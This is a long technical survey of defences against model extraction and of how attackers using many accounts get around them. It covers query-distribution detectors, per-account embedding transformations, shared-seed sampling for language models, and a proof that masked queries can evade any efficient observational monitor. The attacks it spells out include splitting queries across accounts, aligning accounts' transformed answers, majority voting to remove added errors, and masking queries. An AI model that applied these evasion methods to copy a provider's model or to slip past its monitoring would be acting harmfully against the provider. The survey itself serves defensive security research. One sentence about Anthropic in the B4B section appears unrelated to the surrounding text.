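PRADA failed completely once the attacker split the queries, because two queries per account are too few to form a distribution. Its results with a single account suggest that the researchers changed how it works. A detector that waits for more than 100 distances could flag at most half of 200 queries as they arrive, so this version must have started sooner or, after the alarm, marked earlier queries as malicious.

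Two queries per account is also an extreme case. Dziedzic and colleagues gave another attack that uses invented inputs a budget of 20 million queries to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier. That attack would need ten million accounts to send only two queries from each. If it used 100 accounts, each would send 200,000 queries, which would give PRADA enough to test. Even a limit of 100 queries per account would require 200,000 accounts. PRADA could therefore make this kind of attack expensive, even though it is useless against a 1,600-query attack spread over 16 accounts.

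FDINet's results barely changed when the attacker split the queries, so its weakness in this test has little to do with Sybil accounts. It flagged every DisGUIDE query, but also more than half of the honest ones. On MAZE it did no better than guessing. The FDINet paper reported much better results, perhaps partly because its alarm used 50 queries at a time, whereas Schwarzer and colleagues scored each query individually.

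FlowGuard performed equally well in both settings because it doesn't consider which account sent a query. But it blocked 34 of the 200 honest pictures, which would be unacceptable on most services. If one query in a thousand belonged to an attack like MAZE, FlowGuard would block 965 malicious queries and about 170,000 honest ones out of a million, so more than 99% of the blocked queries would come from honest customers. If the errors were independent, a customer who sent ten pictures would have about an 84% chance of having at least one blocked.

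The provider could reduce these errors by acting only after several flags. Under the same assumption, an honest customer's next three queries would all trigger a flag about 0.5% of the time. But the provider would then have to count flags by account, and an attacker who sent two queries from each account would never get three flags on any of them.

The researchers also illustrated FlowGuard with ten queries. With the threshold at 5,000, the five benign pictures scored above 8,000 and the five MAZE queries scored below −1,300. The full test shows that such a clean separation isn't typical.

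Schwarzer and colleagues acknowledge that they used one dataset and one type of model, and ran each condition only once. They did not test FlowGuard on energy-network traffic, its intended use. They also did not test it against an attacker who tries to make queries that the flow would score as likely, and they warn that such an attacker could narrow the gap between attack and honest queries.

FlowGuard works against invented queries because they don't resemble the training data, but attackers with real images are a bigger problem. Ordinary photographs of the right subjects do resemble the training data, so they pass the content test and require no extra computation under calibrated proof of work. Ignoring identity stops attackers from gaining by splitting their queries across accounts, but it also means the detector can't recognise an attack in which each query looks ordinary.

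### A log that all accounts share

A provider can keep PRADA's method of comparing queries but use one log for all accounts, comparing each new query with all recent ones, whoever sent them. Sending an image through one account and its altered version through another then no longer hides that the two are related.

Pooling queries across accounts works better for some tests than others. Schwarzer and colleagues note that an attacker can mix attack queries with other traffic to defeat detectors that combine all accounts. If PRADA ran its normality test on a million pooled queries, the 1,600 from the digit attack would make up 0.16% of them and hardly change the distribution. Searching directly for close matches avoids this dilution but also finds innocent matches, such as a popular picture that many customers upload.

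The shared log creates a privacy problem because one customer's queries affect how the service treats another. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues demonstrated this in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, using a defence against evasion attacks, in which someone makes many small changes to an input until the model misclassifies it. The defence stores an approximate fingerprint of every user's queries and rejects any new query that closely resembles an old one. An attacker can therefore submit a picture to find out whether somebody has already submitted it, because a rejection means that somebody probably has.

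The researchers sent 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures to such a system as if they came from ordinary users, then tested those pictures and 1,000 others. They identified every picture that had been submitted and flagged none of the others. The attacker needs a copy of the picture, so the method can confirm that a particular picture was submitted but can't reveal an unknown one. Confirmation could still matter if, for example, the picture were a medical scan and the service diagnosed a particular disease.

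The same rule lets an attacker disrupt the service. If the service rejects any query similar to an earlier one, an attacker can make other customers' requests fail by first uploading pictures they are likely to send. This resembles exhausting a shared query budget, except that the attacker can choose whom to block.

Debenedetti and colleagues write that no existing extraction detector combined queries from different users, so all were vulnerable to Sybil attacks. They did not build a version of PRADA with a global log, but they expect it would have a similar privacy leak. The size of the leak would probably depend on the test, because a single earlier picture can cause a search for close matches to reject a query but has almost no effect on a normality test over a large pool.

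They suggest that the evasion defence might be improved by rejecting a query only after a randomly chosen number of similar ones. A single rejection would then reveal less about any particular user, but an attacker could send a few related queries before one was rejected. They did not test this idea.

The leak also depends on users seeing the result of the comparison. A provider could answer every query as usual and use matches in the log only to decide which accounts to investigate. A curious customer would then see no immediate rejection to learn from, but an attacker would keep receiving answers until the investigation led to a ban.

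## Giving different accounts different answers

The simulation argument relies on a query getting the same answer whichever account sends it. A provider can prevent this by altering answers differently for each account, which makes answers pooled from several accounts inconsistent with each other. This works best for embeddings, whose individual numbers have no fixed meaning, and badly for labels, because changing a label makes it wrong.

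### The three parts of B4B

*Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* protects encoders that turn pictures into embeddings. It relies on the fact that someone copying the encoder needs embeddings of many kinds of pictures, while an honest customer typically collects embeddings for one task, such as recognising digits, and trains a small classifier on them.

1. **Coverage.** B4B divides the space of possible embeddings into 4,096 buckets, using a hash function that tends to put similar embeddings in the same bucket. It records the fraction of buckets, c, that each account has reached. In tests, 50,000 queries for an ordinary task filled less than 30% of the buckets, while about 100,000 pictures from ImageNet, a large and varied photograph collection, filled 80%.
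2. **Noise.** B4B adds random noise to each embedding, with standard deviation σ = λ(e^(ln(α/λ)·c/β) − 1). The main experiments set α = 1, β = 0.8 and λ = 10^−6. The noise is then about 0.0002 at 30% coverage, 0.03 at 60% and 1 at 80%. At roughly 0.5, classifiers trained on the embeddings do no better than guessing.
3. **Transformation.** B4B gives every account its own secret transformation. It may shuffle the numbers in each embedding, insert constants among them, or multiply the embedding by a random matrix and add a fixed shift.

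The transformation barely reduces accuracy for an honest customer. Suppose the true embedding is r and the customer receives r′ = Ar + t, where A is an invertible matrix. Any classifier that scores w·r + b has an equivalent that scores w′·r′ + b′, with w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw and b′ = b − w′·t. Training on the transformed embeddings can therefore find an equally good classifier. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 90.41% without transformations and 90.24% with them. A second account has a different A and t, so an attacker can't directly combine the two accounts' embeddings. Anthropic restricts reasoning transcripts to one organisation with a similar aim.

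### Matching one account's answers to another's

An attacker can undo the transformations by sending some of the same pictures through both accounts and learning how one set of embeddings maps onto the other. If each account's transformation consists of a matrix and a shift, the mapping between them also consists of a matrix and a shift. Without noise, 2,049 shared pictures would normally be enough to calculate this mapping exactly for embeddings of 2,048 numbers. Shuffling is even weaker, because one shared picture shows the same numbers in two different orders. The transformations therefore need noise, which leaves the attacker with only an approximate mapping.

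The B4B paper tested this with attackers who sent about 100,000 ImageNet queries in total. Each account spent its first 10,000 queries on the shared pictures. The attacker then trained a copy of the encoder on the combined embeddings. To measure the copy's quality, the researchers trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on its embeddings.

| Who queried the encoder | Queries | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
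| Attacker, no defence | 100,000 | 68.1% |
| Attacker, one account | 50,000 | 35.7% |
| Attacker, one account | 100,000 | 12.0% |
| Attacker, two accounts | 2 × 50,000 | 39.6% |
| Attacker, four accounts | 4 × 25,000 | 34.0% |
| Attacker, six accounts | 6 × 16,700 | 26.6% |

Splitting the queries across two accounts produced a much better copy than sending them all through one account, but a far worse copy than the attacker could make without the defence. The defence harmed the copy less on an easier task, recognising clothing, where a copy made through six accounts supported 70.5% accuracy, against 89.0% for one made without the defence.

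The paper concludes that more accounts make extraction impractical, and that with ten accounts the matching would leave no usable data. But that conclusion assumes a fixed total of 100,000 queries, so each of the ten accounts would have 10,000 and spend them all on the shared pictures. If each could send 50,000, together they would collect answers to 400,000 further pictures.

If matching takes v shared queries and each account can send B, every account after the first adds B − v new answers. With v = 10,000 and B = 50,000, an attacker would need 25 accounts instead of 20 to cover a million different pictures. The transformations prevent pooling completely only if B is no larger than v. The paper doesn't report a test in which the total grows with the number of accounts, so it is unclear how much errors in the mappings would limit such an attacker.

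The attacker could also reduce the noise by having each account send pictures of a single subject. In the paper's measurements, pictures of dog breeds filled fewer buckets than ImageNet as a whole. The accounts could form a chain, each sharing some pictures with the next. The paper dismisses this on the grounds that the number of mappings grows faster than exponentially, but a chain of k accounts needs only k − 1. A better reason to doubt the chain is that errors would accumulate along it. The accounts could avoid the chain by all sending one common set of pictures.

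A provider can respond by adding noise sooner. When the researchers lowered β to 0.3, the accuracy of the two-account copy fell to 29.2%, but accuracy for honest customers also fell, to 88.1%. A customer with broad needs, such as an image search company, would probably lose more accuracy.

### The same test on graph networks

*ADAGE* (Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic, 2026) adapted B4B to graph neural networks, which make predictions about items and the links between them. For example, such a network might sort academic papers into subjects using links between papers that share an author. ADAGE groups densely linked items into communities and measures the fraction of these that an account's queries have reached. For models that return embeddings, it uses B4B's noise formula and gives each account a different transformation.

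In the main test, on a network of 3,025 papers, a copy made from undefended embeddings classified 87.3% of papers correctly. ADAGE reduced this to 32.0% for an attacker with one account. Sybil accounts recovered much of the difference:

| Accounts | Accuracy of the copy | Time to match the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.8% | 0.90 hours |
| 5 | 59.5% | 2.12 hours |
| 10 | 66.8% | 4.28 hours |
| 20 | 70.7% | 6.15 hours |

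These figures aren't directly comparable with the single-account result, because the Sybil attackers queried 80% of the papers available to them instead of 25%. Still, going from two accounts to 20 raised accuracy by 17 points, which Xu and colleagues call a marginal improvement. In B4B's test, more accounts made the copy worse, because a fixed total of queries was split among them. ADAGE doesn't report a fixed total for its Sybil test. The noise may also partly average out once the attacker has mapped several accounts' embeddings onto one another.

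Xu and colleagues argue that the computation required would deter attackers, since matching two accounts took about 162 times as much as training a model from scratch, and matching 20 took about 1,107 times as much. But these multiples are large because the model is tiny. Dividing the reported hours by the multiples gives a training time of only about 20 seconds. The six hours needed to match 20 accounts would be a small obstacle to obtaining a valuable model, though matching the accounts of a larger model could take longer. Training from scratch also requires labelled data, which an attacker may not have.

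ADAGE also gives less accurate answers to honest customers whose queries are broad. In one test, a customer's accuracy fell from 87.9% to 85.8% when their queries covered five communities instead of one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary users with very diverse queries will receive stronger penalties.

### Sharing randomness between accounts

Providers can't multiply generated text by a matrix, because customers need to be able to read it. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence for generated text and images that preserves the quality of each answer. It makes different accounts' answers depend on one another, so that pooling them yields less variety.

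A language model chooses each token at random according to calculated probabilities. Software produces that randomness from a starting number called a seed, and a service would normally use a fresh one for every request. Under lossless anti-distillation sampling (LADS), the provider chooses the seed like this:

1. It assigns the query to a bucket of queries with similar meanings.
2. It counts how many queries the account has sent to that bucket, including this one.
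3. It calculates the seed from the bucket and the count, using a secret function that is the same for all accounts.

Suppose a customer asks three times for a solution to the same integral. The count changes each time, so the customer gets three independent solutions. If 50 new accounts each ask once, they all get the same solution. Without the defence, the attacker would have 50 independent attempts to learn from. If the accounts word the question differently, their answers tend to be similar but not identical.

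Diao and colleagues use "lossless" to mean that every answer has the same probability distribution as it would without the defence, and that the answers one account receives remain independent of each other. The provider doesn't have to decide which accounts belong to attackers. But the guarantee applies only within a single account, so researchers who evaluate a model through many accounts would see less varied answers. Diao and colleagues recommend giving these researchers separate access without shared seeds.

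The theory behind LADS depends on how many independent examples an attacker obtains. For a model trained on n such examples, the bound on the gap between its performance on the training data and on new data is proportional to 1/√n. K accounts that make T queries each would normally supply KT examples. In a simplified version without prompts, every account receives the same T outputs, so the attacker has only T examples in total and the bound is √K times larger, or ten times larger for 100 accounts.

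With prompts, the bound depends on NT, where N is the number of buckets involved in the attacker's task. LADS then worsens the bound only if N is much smaller than K. The language experiments used thousands of buckets and only ten versions of each prompt, so this theorem does little to explain their results.

In those experiments, a large Qwen model answered questions in mathematics and programming, and smaller "student" models trained on its answers. The table shows the students' accuracy.

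| Test | Student | Before training | Ordinary answers | LADS answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| MATH, harder problems | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| HumanEval, programming | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

LADS removed between 19% and 44% of the students' gains, so the attacker kept more than half of the benefit in every test. The paper's text reports a larger effect on GSM8K, but those numbers don't match the accuracies in its results table.

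The set-up also suited the defence. The researchers had the Qwen model reword each prompt nine times, then used all ten versions, with about as many buckets as original prompts. An attacker who asked ten different questions would get ten different answers even if the seeds matched, so LADS would probably hinder them less. However, the experiment allowed for imperfect sorting by giving prompts in the same bucket the same seed only 70% of the time.

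Imperfect coupling greatly weakened the defense in an image experiment. The attacker collected a million pictures through 50 accounts and trained an image generator on them. The researchers scored the generator's pictures by their distance from real photographs, with a lower distance meaning better pictures. The distance rose from 8.5 to 29.8 with fully shared noise and perfect sorting, but only to 9.2 when 70% of the noise was shared and 70% of queries were in the right bucket.

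An attacker can also avoid repeated seeds by sending all queries on one topic through one account. LADS guarantees independent answers to that account, as it does to an honest specialist. Diao and colleagues mention this strategy and say that working out the buckets would be "highly nontrivial", though they don't claim that this difficulty guarantees security. The attacker may not need the exact buckets, since sorting questions by topic with a public embedding model would probably avoid many repeated seeds.

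LADS restores one limit that Sybil accounts normally remove. The number of different seeds an attacker can get from a bucket is the largest number of queries that any one of their accounts has sent there. If each account may send B queries, the attacker gets at most B seeds per bucket, however many accounts they use. This limits how many independent answers they can get to the same question, but not how many different questions the accounts can ask.

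### Why labels leave little room

A classifier that always returns its most likely label uses no randomness, so LADS has none to share between accounts. Transforming the labels doesn't help either. If a provider renamed the classes for each account, so that "class 3" meant a cat for one customer and a truck for another, customers would need a key to use the answers, and an attacker would receive a key with every account. Any other change to a label would make it wrong.

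ADAGE gives accounts different answers when the model returns class probabilities. It swaps the top class's probability with that of a randomly chosen class, with probability ρ = 1/(1 + e^(η(1−2τ))), where τ is the fraction of communities the account has reached. The experiments set η to 10, which makes the probability of a swap about 0.2% at τ = 0.2, 12% at τ = 0.4 and 50% at τ = 0.5. For an attacker with one account, this reduced the copy's accuracy from 88.5% to 36.9%. Xu and colleagues offer no transformation to stop Sybil accounts from pooling labels. They suggest requiring more work for revealing queries instead, as Dziedzic and colleagues' puzzles do.

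If the errors are independent across accounts, an attacker can remove most of them by sending the same query through several accounts and taking the majority answer. Suppose a two-class model returns the wrong label 20% of the time. The majority of five accounts is wrong 5.8% of the time, the majority of 11 accounts 1.2%, and the majority of 21 accounts 0.1%. An honest customer with one account still gets a wrong answer to about one query in five.

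More generally, if each answer is wrong with probability p below ½, the majority of n answers is wrong with probability at most e^(−2n(½−p)²). The label-only attack on a linear classifier with 100 features took 664 queries. With p = 0.2, an attacker who repeated each query 53 times and took the majority answer would have at least a 95% chance of getting all 664 labels right. This would take about 35,000 queries, which is a large increase, but a campaign with many accounts could easily send that many. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* rejects flipping labels at a constant rate because majority voting can recover the correct labels, and proposes errors that depend on the data instead.

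An attacker with one account can try the same thing by repeating queries. When Xu and colleagues tested this against ADAGE, repeating each query up to 200 times helped little, but repeating it 2,000 times brought a copy made from embeddings within about 14 points of the result without the defense. They suggest preventing this by always using the same noise for the same query.

For labels, that remedy forces the provider to choose what the errors depend on:

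- If they depend on both the query and the account, repeating a query through one account reveals nothing new, but other accounts give independent answers, and the attacker can take a vote among them.
- If they depend on the query alone, every account gets the same wrong label and voting fails. But then the simulation argument applies again.

In the latter case, the attacker copies a slightly worse model, which is also the model that every honest customer is paying for.

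### Silently altered answers

A provider can alter answers only for accounts it suspects, so that most customers still get unaltered answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend altering answers in their September advisory, and researchers have proposed several ways to do it. Diao and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Kariyappa and Qureshi that returns wrong predictions for queries unlike the data the model normally handles. They also describe QUEEN, a 2025 system that starts altering its outputs once a user's queries pass a sensitivity threshold.

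Altering answers has an advantage over banning an account, because a banned attacker knows to open a new one. An attacker who doesn't notice the altered answers keeps paying for bad data and may train a model on it.

However, an attacker with many accounts can detect altered answers by sending the same test questions through an old account and a new one and comparing the results. If a classifier gives a suspected account wrong labels 20% of the time, 20 test questions have about a 99% chance of exposing at least one error. The comparison is harder for a language model, whose answers vary anyway, but the attacker can use sums or programming problems with answers that software can check.

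An honest customer usually has only one account, so they can't compare its answers with another account's. Many customers also query a model because they don't know the answer. Silently altering answers is therefore more likely to deceive a customer the provider has flagged by mistake than an attacker.

Such mistakes could be common. At FlowGuard's false-alarm rate, a service that changed labels instead of blocking queries would mislabel about one in six pictures from honest customers. A customer whose query is blocked can complain or use another service, but a hospital that receives a wrong diagnosis may act on it. Code generated with a deliberate flaw could stay in a customer's product long after the provider had cleared the customer's account of suspicion.

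A provider could reduce this risk by giving suspected accounts less information instead of false information. A classifier might return "dog" instead of the breed, for example, and a language model might leave out its reasoning. These answers would be less useful to the attacker and to a wrongly suspected customer, but both could still rely on them.

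## Proofs that some extraction looks like ordinary use

The detectors described so far had faults that a better design might avoid. PRADA couldn't test an account until it had more than a hundred distances, and FlowGuard blocked one honest picture in six. But in a 2023 paper for the machine-learning security conference SaTML, Ari Karchmer proved that for some models no efficient detector can succeed, provided that a standard problem in cryptography is as hard as researchers believe.

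The theorem covers observational defences, which look for extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defence is complete if ordinary clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches extractors before they can copy the model. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a service can be complete by accepting everyone or sound by refusing everyone.

### What a complete and sound defence would achieve

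Karchmer first gives a reason to want both properties. Suppose ordinary clients draw their inputs at random from some distribution, so they get only random inputs and the model's labels for them. Suppose also that the defence stops any client from learning more than these random examples would teach. Then anyone who copied the model could have copied it from random examples alone. If no efficient method can learn that kind of model from random examples, no efficient attacker can extract it.

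*Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) describes a kind of model that seems to qualify. Each input has n yes-or-no features, and the model uses two separate, secret groups of about log2 n features. It checks whether the first group contains an odd number of ones, and reverses the result if most of the second group are ones. With 1,000 features and nine in each group, there are about 2^142 ways to choose the groups. By the counting bound, identifying them takes at least 142 labels, and a few hundred random examples would almost certainly rule out every wrong choice. But nobody knows an efficient way to find the right choice from those examples, and even predicting the labels slightly better than chance seems hard.

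This is a rigorous form of the budget argument, whose weak premise was that every possible attack needs some minimum number of queries. Here the defence limits attackers to random examples, so the provider needs a lower bound only for learning from such examples, a problem theorists have studied for decades. That bound is on computation rather than queries. The number of accounts also doesn't matter, because extra accounts only give the attacker more random examples.

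Few commercial models are likely to meet the condition. Their owners trained them on examples, and an attacker with similar inputs can usually train a copy on the model's labels, as Dziedzic and colleagues' attackers did with the right kind of images. A complete defence has to answer the attacker's queries because they are ordinary.

### Two accounts that each look random

The argument about numbers of accounts also relies on the inputs from different accounts being independent, but a Sybil attacker can coordinate them. One account can send random inputs while a second sends the same inputs, each with one randomly chosen feature flipped. When the model's answers to an input and its flipped copy differ, the attacker knows that the flipped feature matters. Each account's inputs are perfectly random on their own, so a test that examines one account at a time can't detect the attack, however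 much computing power it uses.

With about 19,000 pairs, an attacker would have a 95% chance of finding all 18 features in the model with two groups of nine. The attacker could also tell the groups apart, because flipping a feature in the first group always changes the label, while flipping one in the second changes it only about a quarter of the time.

Canetti and Karchmer use this method for models that depend on only a few features, but their learner gets half of each pair from a private source that the observer can't see. Two accounts that the provider can't link would serve the same purpose. *Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand, Caro and colleagues, 2025) summarises a more general version that Holmgren and Jawale studied in 2023. In that version, a learner divides its queries among several servers so that anyone who watches all but one of them learns nothing useful.

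A provider could catch the two accounts by comparing their queries. Two random inputs with 1,000 features differ in about 500 of them, while the attacker's pairs differ in one. To get past a provider that sees every account's queries, an attacker needs queries that look random even when examined together.

### Learning parity with noise

Such queries are possible if the problem called learning parity with noise (LPN) is hard. The task is to find a secret string of bits from random sums of those bits, when some of the sums are wrong. The arithmetic is modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose the secret has three bits and the solver receives three sums:

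- s₁ + s₂ = 1
- s₂ + s₃ = 1
- s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

Subtracting the first from the third gives s₃ = 1, from which s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1 follow. If noise had turned the final 0 into a 1, the same steps would have given 0, 1, 0, which is wrong in every position.

With three bits, the solver could collect more sums and see which of the eight possible secrets fits best, but with 500 bits there are 2^500 possible secrets, too many to check. The solver could instead pick 500 sums and hope they are all correct, but if one sum in eight is wrong, the chance of that is about 10^−29. Someone who could choose the sums could easily find the secret by requesting each one repeatedly and taking the majority answer.

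Nobody has proved that LPN is hard. Cryptographers have relied on it since the early 1990s, according to *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and Li, 2026), but the theoretical evidence for its hardness is weaker than for the related problem behind much lattice cryptography. Researchers have shown that solving random instances of that related problem would also solve the hardest cases of certain lattice problems. The comparable results for LPN start from problems that a computer can already solve in only slightly more than polynomial time, so they can't rule out an equally fast attack on LPN. The paper also reports that an algorithm that solves even a small fraction of random LPN instances would lead to one that solves almost all instances of a smaller size.

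Karchmer's theorem assumes that LPN has subexponential hardness, which is a stronger condition than having no polynomial-time attack. In Canetti and Karchmer's version, it means that solving LPN with n secret bits takes more than about 2^√n steps. *Expanding Codes with Polynomial Stretch* (2026) notes that the known attacks on ordinary LPN are subexponential. The fastest take roughly 2^(n/log n) steps, which for large n is still far more than the assumption requires.

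### Hiding a query behind a mask

Canetti and Karchmer invented covert learning for cases such as a biologist who must run experiments in public but doesn't want onlookers to learn from the results. A covert learner must find a hypothesis about as good as the best in its chosen class. There must also be an efficient program, called a simulator, that sees only random examples but produces a record of queries and answers that no efficient observer can distinguish from the learner's. Such an observer therefore learns no more from watching the learner than it could from random examples.

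The simplest method extracts a model that outputs the parity of a hidden set of features, meaning whether the number of ones among them is odd. Sending an input with a single one would reveal whether that feature is in the set, but it would look suspicious.

1. The attacker sends a batch of random inputs and records the answers.
2. The attacker secretly selects some of those inputs and adds them together, feature by feature, modulo 2. The total is the mask.
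3. The attacker adds the mask to the query they really want to make, flips a few features at random and sends the result.
4. For a parity model, the answer to a sum of inputs is the sum of the answers. The attacker subtracts the recorded answers for the selected inputs, which usually leaves the answer to the hidden query.

Suppose a model takes four features and outputs the parity of the first and third. The attacker wants to know whether the first feature affects the output.

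| Input | Features | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| First selected input | 0 1 1 0 | 1 |
| Second selected input | 1 1 0 1 | 1 |
| Hidden query | 1 0 0 0 | not sent |
| Random flips | 0 1 0 0 | not sent |
| Masked query, the sum of all four | 0 1 1 1 | 1 |

Subtracting the first two answers from the last gives 1 − 1 − 1, which is 1 modulo 2, so the first feature matters. The random flip didn't affect the result because it landed on a feature that the model ignores. If it had landed on the first or third, the result would have been wrong, so the attacker repeats the process with fresh masks and takes a majority vote. In Canetti and Karchmer's version, the model's answers also contain errors, and each attempt is guaranteed only to be right more than 50.1% of the time.

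The random flips conceal the attack. Without them, the provider could use linear algebra to discover how the attacker built each masked query. Each feature of the mask is a sum of the attacker's secret choices, and the flips make some of these sums wrong. A solver for the learning parity with noise (LPN) problem receives exactly this kind of data, so anyone who could efficiently distinguish masked queries from random inputs could also solve LPN.

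Decision trees take more work to extract. A decision tree classifies an input by checking one feature after another. A weighted vote of parities, each over a few features, can approximate a small tree well. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin published a method in 1989 that finds these parities with chosen queries, and Canetti and Karchmer masked those queries. Because the model isn't itself a parity, the attacker can no longer decode any single answer, but the answers together still correlate faintly with the parities that approximate the tree.

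### The incompleteness theorem

An efficient defence that is complete must at least accept clients who send random inputs. If it rejected covert attackers noticeably more often than those clients, the provider could use it to distinguish masked queries from random ones, and so break LPN. The defence must therefore accept attackers about as often as ordinary clients, so it isn't sound. For example, a defence that rejects 1% of ordinary clients would reject only about 1% of attackers.

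Karchmer's incompleteness theorem shows that, if the subexponential LPN assumption holds, no efficient observational defence is both complete and sound for models that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute. The provider can't get around this limit by using its knowledge of the model, because Canetti and Karchmer's privacy guarantee for decision trees holds even against an observer who chose the model. Khilar proves a statistical counterpart for campaigns whose queries follow the same distribution as real users' queries.

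Canetti and Karchmer also extend the method to an observer who changes the answers, which weakens the case for silently altering them. The attacker needs some correctly labelled random examples from elsewhere. It randomly sends some of these inputs in place of masked queries and checks the answers against the known labels. An efficient provider can't tell which queries are tests, so it can't corrupt only the useful answers. The attacker either gets a good copy or notices the tampering and stops.

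### What it means for splitting queries

The attack is non-adaptive, meaning no query depends on an earlier answer. In the parity method, the attacker can prepare the random inputs and the masked queries together, send them in any order and decode at the end. Canetti and Karchmer point out that their decision-tree queries can also be sent in a single batch.

A covert attacker can therefore keep every account busy, unlike someone running a binary search. Each account gets its share of the list at the start, and the accounts never need to communicate. The number of rounds R in the earlier formula for the length of an attack falls to one, so slow answers delay the attack once instead of at every step. If the provider bans an account halfway through, the attacker can give its unanswered queries to another account without redesigning the attack.

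How the attacker divides the list among accounts doesn't affect concealment either. If the whole list looks random to every efficient test, so does any part of it that the attacker selects without regard to the secret masks. A provider therefore gains nothing by pooling all the accounts. A covert attacker doesn't need Sybil accounts to avoid detection, only to get around a cap on the number of queries.

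### How far the theorem reaches

Such a cap could still be a serious obstacle. Canetti and Karchmer prove that the number of queries is polynomial in the number of features, but the exponent is large. For n features, masking weakens the correlation that the attacker relies on by a factor of roughly n^2.4, and the number of queries grows with the square of that factor. For 100 features and parities whose correlation with the label is at least 0.1, their formula gives about three trillion queries, leaving out constant factors and repetitions. Without the loss from masking, it would give fewer than 700. Sending three trillion queries would take about 12 weeks even with 25,000 accounts, each sending a thousand queries a minute.

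A detector that forced attackers to hide in this way would therefore greatly increase the number of queries they need, even though it couldn't prevent extraction in principle. But the three trillion figure is for one method, and a better method could need far fewer queries. So far, covert learning "has not seen much progress in terms of new algorithms", according to Anand and colleagues, who include Karchmer. They suggest that its reliance on hardness assumptions and its strict definition may be the reasons. Their paper avoids those assumptions in several quantum settings, but leaves the consequences for model extraction to future work.

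The theorem also applies only to small decision trees, which modern image classifiers and language models are not. Canetti and Karchmer's method still works on other yes-or-no models, but it guarantees only that the copy's error is at most four times that of the small tree that best imitates the model, plus a small margin. If the best tree disagrees with the model on 2% of inputs, the copy disagrees on at most slightly more than 8%. If the best tree disagrees on 12.5%, the guarantee allows an error of 50%, which is no better than guessing.

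Canetti and Karchmer's decision-tree result also assumes that ordinary queries are uniformly random bits. A picture made of random bits looks like static, which an image service could refuse without turning away real customers. Karchmer extended covert learning to some distributions in which the features are independent but not evenly balanced, though only for models that depend on a logarithmic number of features. Neighbouring pixels depend on each other, as do successive words. Nobody has shown that masked queries could pass for photographs or customers' prompts, so a detector tuned to realistic inputs may still work against existing attacks, although its designer can't rely on a general proof that watching queries is enough.

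Finally, the masks hide only what the attacker asks. The theorem doesn't rule out linking accounts through payment or network records, so a provider could still easily connect a thousand accounts that pay with the same card, even if their queries are perfectly disguised.

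## Finding a campaign across accounts from its queries

A provider that can't connect a campaign's accounts through payment, network or device records still has every query from every account, and it can look for groups of accounts whose queries are unusual in the same way. Karchmer's theorem doesn't rule this out for queries written in ordinary language.

Khilar tested the idea on real chat traffic in the October 2026 preprint on the limits of query monitoring. The preprint is unreviewed work by one independent researcher, so its numbers need more caution than results that several groups have confirmed. Khilar did publish the code and a log of 184 predictions written before the experiments, including 74 that failed.

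### How the monitor picks a group

The monitor runs once a week.

1. A sentence encoder turns each query into an embedding, so queries on similar subjects get similar numbers. The monitor combines each account's embeddings into a topic profile.
2. It subtracts the profile that the same number of ordinary queries would produce, based on the previous four weeks. It then rescales the remainder so that chance variation is equally large in every direction. An account that keeps returning to one subject is left with a large deviation towards that subject.
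3. It removes the change that all accounts share that week and scales every account's deviation to the same length. For each pair of accounts it calculates the cosine of the angle between their deviations, which is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated.
4. It gives each account a weight v, chosen to make the sum of v_a · v_b · cos(a, b) over all pairs as large as possible while the squared weights add up to one. Accounts that deviate in the same direction get large weights. The fewest accounts that together hold half of the total weight become the suspect group.
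5. It scores the group by how strongly its queries concentrate on a broad topic, compared with how often they nearly repeat one another. If the score exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

The scaling in step 3 makes a large difference. Suppose a student who sends only chemistry homework has a deviation of length 10, while 50 campaign accounts each have one of length 3. A search that weighs accounts by the size of their deviations may pick the student. After scaling, the student is a single account that resembles no other, while the 50 campaign accounts resemble each other. Khilar calls this version hollowed selection because it also removes each account's similarity to itself.

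The provider sets the threshold from the scores of whole past weeks. Simulating ordinary weeks by shuffling queries between accounts would break up the groups of real users that should not trigger the monitor. Thresholds also go out of date. When Khilar set them once on early weeks, they produced alarms in 12% of later weeks without a campaign, instead of the intended 1%.

### Ordinary users who move together

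Honest users often send similar queries at the same time. A homework deadline can lead hundreds of students to ask about the same problems, and a company may send prompts from one template through several accounts. Groups like these stand out every week, so a campaign is detectable only if it stands out more than any of them.

Khilar calls this the benign-coordination barrier. For a false-alarm rate α of 1%, the barrier is the score that the most distinctive ordinary group stays below in 99% of weeks. It depends only on ordinary traffic, so a provider can measure it without having seen a campaign.

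Detection is limited if ordinary groups of accounts sometimes behave exactly like the campaign. Suppose such a group appears in a given week with probability π, independently of the other traffic. Then any test with a false-alarm rate of α catches the campaign at most α/π of the time.

For example, suppose a matching group appears in 100 of 1,000 weeks without a campaign, so π is 10%. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about ten alarms in those 1,000 weeks. Even if all ten fell in weeks with a matching group, the monitor would flag the group only 10% of the time. It can't distinguish the campaign from the group, so it catches the campaign at most 10% of the time. If matching groups appeared in half of all weeks, the limit would be 2%.

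A campaign that differs slightly from every ordinary group is detectable in principle, but detection may take a long time, during which the attacker keeps collecting answers. The best possible test needs about ln(1/α)/D weeks on average, where α is the false-alarm probability and D is the relative entropy, a measure of how much the campaign changes the distribution of weekly scores. At α = 1%, that is about nine weeks for D = 0.5 and 92 weeks for D = 0.05.

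Khilar also worked out how many useful answers an attacker could collect while staying close to ordinary traffic. Suppose a fraction p of ordinary queries concern the skill the attacker wants. Someone who sends n ordinary queries gets pn useful answers anyway. Before an ideal monitor would be expected to notice, the attacker can add only about

√(2p(1 − p) · n · ln(1/α))

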